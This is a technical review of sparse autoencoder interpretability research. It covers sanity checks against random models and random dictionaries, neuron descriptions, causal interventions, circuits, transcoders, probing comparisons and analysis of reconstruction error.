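If a high score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned, then a model that has learned nothing should get a low one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at various depths, with 32 latents active per token and 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. They did this for five versions of each model:

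- the trained model;
- the model at the start of training, before it had learned anything;
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights in each matrix;
- the same, but with the trained vectors for the vocabulary tokens left in place;
- as a control, the trained model with a new random vector in place of each token's usual one every time the token occurs, so that "cat" never looks the same twice.

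Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and then judged marked passages in the fuzzing test. The score was the probability of ranking a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5. In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained model and the three random ones largely overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Among the smallest models, the random ones scored worse relative to the trained ones. Training some of the SAEs on 1 billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

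The control suggests that random models, like the shuffled model of Bricken and colleagues, do well because each token has its own pattern of activity even without training. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one latent's strongest examples were all on the word "trainers", and another's were all on "papers".

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens in its strongest examples. Entropy is 0 if all the activity is on one token, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it is spread evenly over four. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

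This agrees with the control that Bricken and colleagues ran in 2023 better than it first appears. Heap and colleagues cite that study as one in which the scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, but they did so only when single-token latents were excluded. In both studies, the trained models' advantage lies in latents that respond to more than a single token.

The result also weakens the comparison with neurons, because an SAE could beat neurons on these tests just by working out which token the model is reading. The result does not show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and Heap and colleagues say they don't claim this. They cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They think language may differ because its concepts are often rare, which gives even a random network's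 activity a sparse structure that an SAE can find.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions, all with 73,728 latents and trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A frozen encoder keeps its random patterns, so training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

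The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing would score 0.5.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 |
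| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 |

For the description test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE, then for each one classified 50 passages that activate it and 50 random ones that don't. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

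The second conclusion is better supported than the first. The description test depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, so good descriptions of its latents don't show that random latents are interpretable. The SAE with a frozen encoder is the fair test of that, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The description test also uses the easy negatives that let broad descriptions pass, which leaves less room for a fully trained SAE to score higher than the others.

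The soft-frozen limit is also fairly loose. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, and in 2,304 dimensions almost every feature is nearly at right angles to a random vector. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 to at most 0.31, probing accuracy fell only slightly further, to 0.64. This result is more convincing evidence that probing is a poor test of the directions. But "match" is too strong, because over three training runs each, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained and in 21 of 30 for probing.

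Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. By the earlier rule of thumb, interference is greater here than in Gemma, at about 0.45 of a full-strength signal for 20 features in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.26 for 160 features in 2,304. The directions were still recoverable, since TopK found 99.9% of them when all were equally common. On that same equally common data, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the 3,200 directions, so an SAE can reconstruct its input decently while getting almost every direction wrong.

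### The latents that do most of the work

Average scores give every latent the same weight, but an SAE uses its latents very unevenly. Zhang and Wang therefore rank latents by dominance. For latent $i$ on input $x$, this is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

or the latent's share of all the activation on that input. They average it over inputs. If three latents are active at 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and a wrong description of the first one would misrepresent most of the activity. In the SAEs they studied, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation.

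*Decomposing the Distributed Neurons of a Transformer Layer with Sparse Autoencoders* scores a description of a latent by dividing the latent's activations into low, medium and high, and showing a language model one text from each group. The model has to rank the three texts by activation using only the description. Guessing succeeds one time in six. This method avoids test sets in which a rare latent never fires, and it requires the description to account for how strongly the latent fires as well as whether it fires.

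Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 latents. The model ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The dominant quarter did worse in 65% of the SAEs. The gap was largest for BatchTopK (5.9 percentage points) and TopK (5.1). Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no significant gap. Zhang and Wang think this may be because the ones they tested had many active latents. The average gap persisted when they compared latents that fire about equally often, and when they changed the models that wrote and judged the descriptions.

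The evidence supports the direction of this result well, but the effect is modest. The average is about 63.5% when every latent counts equally. Weighting by dominance would lower it only to 61.8% even if the dominant quarter supplied all of the activation, unless the few latents at the very top score much lower than the rest of their quarter. Zhang and Wang also sometimes treat dominance, which measures a latent's share of activation, as its share of the model's computation, but a large activation can have little effect on the output.

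Redundancy among dominant latents is a larger effect. Zhang and Wang call two latents redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a latent in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In ordinary ReLU SAEs, about 25% of the ten most dominant latents had a redundant partner within the dominant quarter.

Some redundant latents look distinct because they fire in different places. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they fired 316 and 57 times but fired together only seven times, yet their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74. Adding either direction to the stream where neither latent was active raised the score of the same target word by a similar amount. It is clear when each latent fires, but a reader couldn't tell from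 that alone that they write nearly the same thing. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, about 22% fired in largely separate places.

### Better descriptions of neurons

A low score can mean that a unit responds to unrelated things, or that the describer missed what the unit's examples have in common. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed how much the describer matters in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for about five cents per neuron.

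Llama has a gated MLP, so a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Choi and colleagues described the two ends separately. One neuron is most positive on words such as "east" and "eastern" and most negative in texts about the Pacific Northwest. A single list sorted by the absolute value of the activation would mix the positive and negative examples.

They then had a model write many candidate descriptions for each end of a neuron and kept the one that best predicted held-out activity. For one neuron in the last layer, the strongest examples included a legal notice in capitals, a Russian sentence about data sets and an Italian one about black holes. Four of the five candidates scored below 0.3, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". The fifth, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86.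 The neuron responds to a spelling, so someone looking for a topic would have called it polysemantic.

For each neuron, Choi and colleagues kept the best of 25 descriptions written by a model trained on earlier top-scoring descriptions. On 100 random neurons, these descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who had about three attempts per neuron. But the scoring relied on a second model, which had been trained to predict activity from similar descriptions. With a predictor that lacked this training, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, respectively. Changing the predictor changed the scores far more than switching between human and machine descriptions did, so comparing a neuron's score in one study with a latent's score in another tells us very little.

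The test also favored neurons. It used the 20 texts that activate the neuron most and only five random ones, so it hardly covered weaker activations and rarely detected descriptions that were too broad. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may not fit the rest of a neuron's range, and mention "bible" neurons that activate on text unrelated to the Bible. Later work also emphasizes strong activations. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the newer model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in which concise descriptions predicted neurons' strong activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses neuron descriptions alongside methods that trace which neurons contribute to an output.

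### Neurons and latents on the same test

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the latents of transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. Like Choi and colleagues, they treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two units. They measured how well a judge could tell the texts that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as latents on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range of activation.

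Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of the latents were essentially neurons, with an encoder pattern and decoder direction that both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these latents made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, and 58% to 83% of latent activations. In the layer they studied most closely, such a latent typically fired about a third as often as its neuron. The dictionary may therefore help interpretability partly by leaving out a neuron's weaker and more mixed activations, which a threshold on the neuron could also do.

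A threshold would not help with concepts that have no neuron. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent and the neuron that best predicted the phrase, then checked whether the text that most activated each one contained it. The text did for 76% of the latents and almost none of the neurons. But they are unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases as separate features.

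The claim that latents are more interpretable than neurons holds across the full range of activation, where Jermyn's blind ratings and this automated test agree. It also holds for narrow contexts that no neuron picks out. It doesn't hold for the strongest activations, at least when researchers separate positive and negative activations and compare neurons with transcoder latents. Many neurons do have usable descriptions, contrary to the stronger claim that they have none.

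## Features against neurons in tests of cause and effect

Researchers usually describe a latent based on the text that activates it, but this is weak evidence of how the latent affects the model's output. A latent that fires on French might make the model write French, or it might have almost no effect because no later layer uses its direction. To find out, researchers change one unit or a small set of units partway through a run, as in the steering of Claude 3 Sonnet, and compare the output with that of an unchanged run.

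A good test checks that an intervention changes the intended property and leaves related properties the same. If an intervention meant to change the country that the model assigns to a city also changes the continent, the units involved carry information about more than the country. These tests avoid most of the problems with automated interpretability because no language model has to write or grade a description. But in several of the best-known tests, "neuron" means a coordinate of the residual stream or of a layer's output, so those tests provide little evidence about MLP neurons.

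### Reading an effect from the weights

In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues read the tokens that a latent promotes directly from the weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied the same idea to SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They also did the reverse, taking the dot product of a latent's encoder pattern with each token's input vector to find which tokens should activate it. Both calculations are approximations in a deep model because they leave out the layers in between.

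Liu and Deng counted a latent as "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One such latent promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". About 24% of the latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met all three criteria when judged by the tokens they promote. These shares depend on the cut-offs, each of which Liu and Deng set at the median of a single layer, so at most half the latents in that layer could pass. The trend with depth is more robust. In Llama, the share of latents that promote a coherent set of tokens rises from almost none in the first layers to over half in the last, while the share that recognise a coherent set falls.

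They then tested the predictions by switching off 100 semantic latents per layer, each on the text that activates it most strongly. For comparison with each one, they switched off a latent of matching size that was active at the same position but had failed the criteria. The semantic latent changed the score of its predicted token more in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic latents, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

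The latents that failed may still matter, because a latent can change what later layers compute, or which tokens they attend to, without promoting any particular word. You would not see that effect in the latent's activating text or its list of promoted tokens.

### Changing a city's country but not its continent

Researchers use an interchange intervention to test whether units separate two facts. Suppose the model processes one prompt about Toronto and another about Tokyo. The researchers copy the values of the supposed "country" units from the Tokyo run into the Toronto run. If those units encode only the country, the model should now place Toronto in Japan when the prompt is about countries, but still in North America when it is about continents.

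Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) ran this test on 40 cities in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. Their "neurons" are the 768 residual-stream coordinates at the city's token, not MLP neurons. They compared these with the latents of four public SAEs and with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn directions that carry one fact and not the other. DAS shows how much separation is possible. For the coordinates and the latents, they trained a mask to select which units to copy, then tested it on held-out pairs of cities.

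The score is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the country and one for preserving the continent:

| Units copied | Score at layer 1 | Score at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 94% | 94% |
| Residual-stream coordinates | 71% | 73% |
| Latents, OpenAI's TopK SAE | 73% | 70% |
| Latents, Joseph Bloom's SAE | 43% | 64% |
| Latents, two SAEs from Apollo Research | 54% and 59% | 44% and 44% |

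Only OpenAI's SAE matched the coordinates, at about 70%, and no SAE came close to DAS. The tie is not very informative, because the coordinates hardly separate the country from the continent. At layer 1, the mask for the country copied 89% of the coordinates, which changed the country correctly 96% of the time but preserved the continent only 46% of the time. In the opposite test, where the continent should change and the country stay the same, the mask copied just 12% of the coordinates. The country stayed the same 97% of the time, but the continent changed correctly only 48% of the time.

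If slightly under half the pairs of cities share a continent, copying everything in the first test and nothing in the second would give about the same results. OpenAI's SAE shows the same pattern, with accuracies of 95% and 51% in the first test. A score near 70% therefore probably means close to no separation. The DAS result shows that the stream contains directions that separate the facts, so the SAEs missed them.

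Some of the SAEs' losses to neurons come simply from reconstruction error. Copying latents means running the model on the SAE's reconstruction, and latents can't transfer a fact that the reconstruction has lost. At layer 1, GPT-2 kept 95% of its knowledge of these cities with the reconstruction from OpenAI's SAE, but only about half with Bloom's.

### More models and more variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, extended the test to larger models. It also uses "neuron" to mean a coordinate of any hidden vector, and all its comparisons with SAEs are on the residual stream.

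In one test by Mueller and colleagues, the model answers multiple-choice questions. They suppose that it first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. To tell these two steps apart, they use pairs of questions. For example, the right answer to the first question might be the fourth option, D. The second question might have options labelled P, Q, R and S, with the second option, Q, as the right answer. Copying the position from the second question into the first should make the model answer B, while copying the letter should make it answer Q.

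The results below are for Gemma 2 2B, with latents from Gemma Scope. Each number is the percentage of interventions that gave the predicted output, averaged over layers.

| Variable | DAS | Coordinates | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Language of a city | 62 | 54 | 53 | 45 |
| Answer letter, science questions | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 |
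| Answer position, science questions | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |

The latents did worse than the plain coordinates on every variable, and the order was the same in Llama 3.1 8B. This seems odd, since the Pythia tests found such coordinates no more interpretable than random directions. The coordinates probably did better because the mask can select as many of the 2,304 as it needs, and several hundred together can encode a fact even if none of them means anything alone. The test measures whether some set of units isolates the fact, and it uses labelled examples to find that set, which nobody could have found by reading the coordinates.

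The SAEs again lost some information. In the best layer for the answer letter, copying the whole vector gave the predicted output every time, while copying latents did so 89% of the time. The mask could select every latent, so a perfect SAE should have matched the whole vector. At least part of the shortfall must come from reconstruction errors or from how the mask was trained, not from latents that mix letter and position.

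### Circuits in latents and in neurons

Another way to compare units is to count how many it takes to produce a behaviour. A circuit is a set of units that reproduces the behaviour when everything else in the model is held at its average value. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the parents" is followed by "are" and "the parent" by "is". In harder sentences, other nouns come between the subject and the verb, as in "the athlete that the managers like".

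They measured the behaviour with a number $m$, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verb forms. A unit matters if $m$ changes when they replace the unit's activation $a$ with its value $a'$ on the sentence with the other subject. Trying this separately for every unit would take too long, so they estimated the effect from the gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

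For better accuracy, they combined gradients from ten points between the two values. They kept the units with the largest effects and computed the circuit's faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all averaged})}$$

If $m$ is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3 with only the circuit left alone, faithfulness is 75%.

Marks and colleagues found that circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour they studied when the nodes were latents, while about 1,500 "neurons" explained only half. Removing a few nodes from the latent circuits destroyed the behaviour, whereas doing the same with neurons required removing hundreds. People also rated the latents as more interpretable than the neurons.

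The latent circuits had an advantage because they could include the SAEs' errors as nodes. Each error is a vector of 512 numbers, so it can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and they repeated it without the error nodes. Removing the errors from the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

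The choice of neurons is a bigger problem. Marks and colleagues used coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs as their neurons, so their result doesn't show that MLP neurons make large circuits.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of test with the hidden units of the MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuits were about 100 times smaller than with coordinates of the MLPs' outputs. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents, but the remaining gap closed with a better way of ranking the units. This method, called RelP, computes gradients through a simplified model in which the nonlinear steps become linear. Llama's activation function, for instance, is $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ here is a smooth switch between 0 and 1, and RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.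 The final tests all used the original model. About 200 neurons then gave almost perfect faithfulness, and averaging out those neurons removed almost all of the behaviour. (The same neuron at two different tokens counts twice.)

This shows that circuits of neurons don't have to be huge, although the earlier result seemed to imply that they do. A dictionary trained on the neurons' activations might still add something, because the comparison only used SAEs trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues suggest that Llama's gated MLPs may make its activity sparser. If so, older models with ungated MLPs, such as GPT-2 Small, may need larger circuits.

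The paper acknowledges that two hundred neurons are also too many for a person to follow easily. To see whether a neuron circuit could be readable, Arora and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Llama questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling each group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried. These results suggest that some individual neurons have a clear role in the computation, but the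 23 were chosen because they looked meaningful, and the other 234 were left out of the groups.

### Replacing the neurons with transcoders

An SAE can describe an MLP's output, but tracing how the MLP computed it still requires going through the neurons. A transcoder avoids this because it takes the MLP's input, so its latents can replace the neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder for two of Anthropic's models, a small one with 18 layers and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ is the vector of latent activations at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

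$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

where each matrix $W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}$ holds the directions that the latents of layer $k$ write at layer $\ell$.

For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. One latent's contribution to another's score is then its activation times a fixed weight, so they can draw the whole computation as a graph. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate latents for each word's first letter in the right position in the acronym, which promote "DAG".

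The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLPs exactly. The largest one for the small model has 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active. These errors build up when latents replace every MLP at once. In the small model, the most likely next token then matched the original on only 50% of the test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts where the model was more than 80% confident, so the match on ordinary text would be higher.)

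The graphs include the missing part of each MLP's output as an "error node". This makes the output exactly right, but the graphs don't explain where the error nodes come from. In one graph presented as representative, 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by each node's influence, came from latents or tokens rather than errors. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figures were 78% and 37%.

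Here the baseline was MLP neurons, and both kinds of transcoder did much better on every measure. But Ameisen and colleagues set all neurons below a threshold to zero. For the graphs, they chose the threshold at which the surviving activations were about as interpretable as the latents of their smallest dictionaries. This is a reasonable way to compare how much of the model a readable set of units can explain, but a poor way to test whether neurons are good units for tracing a circuit, because the full set of neurons reproduces the MLP without error. Arora and colleagues criticise the study for leaving out the simpler comparison with the full set.

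A graph that gives the right output can still describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore removed latents' contributions from the original model and measured the effect on other latents. The graphs' predicted influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. One layer after the same disturbance, the responses of the original model and its replacement had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

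The graphs also leave out whatever determines the attention patterns. When asked which year the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The multiple-choice tests in *MIB* were designed to isolate this kind of step.

Other groups have since built their own versions for open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents.

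### Detecting known concepts

If latents correspond to concepts that the model uses, they should also help with practical tasks. A common task is probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect some property of the text. Probing has known correct answers, so it is harder to pass by luck than a test based on descriptions, although it doesn't involve an intervention.

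Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Most of their results are for Gemma 2 9B. The five standard baseline methods could use the entire residual-stream vector, so the paper compares SAE latents with all the coordinates together, not with neurons. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

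Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each task on validation data, because picking on test data would have favoured the side with more methods to try. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options, then compared the results on the test data. With plenty of examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes made the average result slightly worse. They had expected latents to help more when data were scarce or one class was rare, but found no average gain there either. SAE probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression in separate tests with mislabelled examples and with test text that differed from the training text.

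Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on a single safety-related task, detecting requests for harmful help. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on datasets and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) that the probes had not seen. A linear probe on the whole vector was nearly perfect even on this new material. No probe on a single latent could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

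Part of the reason is again that the SAE discards information, since a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original vector. Another possible reason, which fits their suggestion that the probe may combine many concepts, is that the dictionary divides harmful requests too finely. Suppose there are separate latents for requests about weapons, malware, poisons and so on, and each one's direction is

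$$d_i = 0.6\,h + 0.8\,u_i$$

where $h$ is a direction that all harmful requests share and $u_i$ is specific to one kind. All these directions have length 1, and $h$ is at right angles to every $u_i$. A probe along $h$ reads 0.6 for every kind, including kinds that were not in its training data. A probe that uses latents learns a weight only for the ones active in training. If a new request activates only the poison latent, and no training example did, that probe misses it. Every latent in this example has an accurate description, yet together they generalise worse than a direction that nobody has tried to describe.

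Latents can be easier to interpret than the alternatives but no better for control. One possible reason is that a label for each unit helps a person choose among units, but helps much less when a method can use labelled data to select hundreds of coordinates or learn a new direction for the task.

### Finding unknown concepts

Defenders of SAEs reply that the hardest part is already done before these tests begin. Someone training a probe or DAS has to know which concept to look for and have examples of it. Training an SAE requires neither, so its main use may be to find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

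Smith and colleagues quickly found from the SAE latents that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in brackets, which a probe could have exploited. They corrected this before comparing the methods, so the linear probes benefited from the SAE too. They remain interested in using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures, but no longer expect SAEs to transform the field. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find problems in datasets, but got similar results with simpler methods. A related post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, leaves open the possibility that future SAEs will be more useful than current ones.

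The best evidence for the reply comes from Marks and colleagues, who used latents to correct a biased classifier. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced set, its output matched the person's profession 62% of the time and their gender 87% of the time. Marks and colleagues found the 67 latents that most affected the classifier, examined what each one responded to and promoted, and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54%, close to chance. They used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

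The researchers gave up on doing the same with "neurons" because they could interpret almost none of them. They used the balanced labels to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender bias. Switching those off raised accuracy on profession only to 75.5%, and the classifier still matched gender 73% of the time. Comparing equal numbers of neurons and latents favours latents, since in the grammar task it took hundreds of neurons to do what a few latents did. These "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream and of the layers' outputs, so the experiment does not show whether a person could have corrected the classifier by reading descriptions of its MLP neurons.

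## What the features leave out, and whether another set would do as well

A dictionary can have any of three faults even if people can name its latents and the latents have the effects their names suggest. It is incomplete if part of the layer's activity is missing from it. It is not unique if a different set of latents would rebuild the same activity equally well. It is false if it implies something untrue about the model. Each fault can occur without the others, though they are easy to confuse. For example, the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked latents for about 40% of London's boroughs, but this isn't evidence against the latents it had for the rest.

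### What the error contains

Gao and colleagues found that the curve that best fitted their reconstruction errors, $x - \hat{x}$, levelled off above zero as dictionaries grew. This is a reason to doubt that the error consists of features too rare to have been assigned a latent, since a larger dictionary would eventually remove such an error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, later studied the error itself by measuring how much of it they could predict from the activation.

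Different faults in an SAE leave different kinds of error, only some of which are linear in the activation $x$. In the two-unit example with French and code at right angles, suppose the SAE has a latent for French but none for code. On the activation (1, 7), it recovers the French part and leaves the code part, (−3, 4), as error. The error is always the part of $x$ along the code direction, so multiplying $x$ by one fixed matrix predicts it perfectly. Now suppose the SAE has both latents, but the French one stays off below a strength of 2. French at strength 1 then leaves an error of size 1 and French at strength 3 leaves none, so no fixed matrix can predict the error in both cases.

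Engels, Smith and Tegmark therefore split the error in two:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + \text{nonlinear error}$$

where $B$ is the matrix that predicts the error best. They did this for 329 public SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The linear part, $Bx$, accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and for about half in many of the SAEs. It was not just shrinkage, which would make the linear part point the same way as $x$, with a cosine near 1. The cosine was about 0.5.

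In the middle layers, wider dictionaries with the same number of active latents had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. New latents therefore seem to capture what was previously linear error, and Engels, Smith and Tegmark expect the nonlinear error to remain however wide the dictionary gets. They also replaced the one-step encoder with a greedy search over the same directions. This lowered the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error, so badly placed thresholds like the one in the French example can't be the main cause of that error.

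To see whether the nonlinear part contained undiscovered features, they trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These gaps are too small to show that the two parts differ in kind. There is better evidence in the fact that the nonlinear error stayed constant as dictionaries widened, but this trend comes from a few middle layers, and in some other layers the error fell.

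A large linear part doesn't prove that features are missing either. If the stream carried dense activity in some subspace, with no sparse structure for latents to pick out, the SAE would miss most of it and a matrix could predict what it missed. But both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels, Smith and Tegmark added either part back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

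### How much the error matters

Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction worsens a model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. If this is right, SAEs would be systematically losing the information the model most depends on.

The comparison depends on what counts as a random direction. A truly random one spreads the change evenly over hundreds of dimensions, and the model may be insensitive to most of them. Real activations differ from one another along particular directions, and an SAE's errors are likely to lie among those. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used an improved baseline, which, as Engels, Smith and Tegmark describe it, moves an activation along the difference between two real ones. Against this baseline, the errors no longer had an unusually large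 effect. They are therefore less puzzling, but they still do about as much harm as mixing in a little of the activity from some other text.

The total damage can be large, and the GPT-4 SAE, which set the model back by the equivalent of 90% of its training compute, was not unusual. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best SAEs of the time usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The same increase in loss, measured in nats, represents more compute in a good model than in a poor one. Lowering the prediction loss from 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more compute than lowering it from 5.0 to 4.5, but the two count equally on a linear scale. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion to compute is sensible but difficult, because the right scaling curve is hard to find. The estimate also covers only one SAE at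 one layer, while tracing a computation through the model requires several at once.

### The circle of weekdays

An SAE can also reconstruct an activation well and still miss how its parts are related. Each latent has one direction, which suits a feature that is more or less present, such as French text. But the days of the week repeat in a cycle, and placing them along one line would put two neighboring days, such as Sunday and Monday, at opposite ends.

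*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible to simpler ones if some rotation and shift of the space it occupies splits it into two parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or never occur together, as breeds of dog might. A circle can't be split in either way, because a point's horizontal position always restricts its vertical one.

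They searched for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilding the activity from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for months and for the years of the 20th century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

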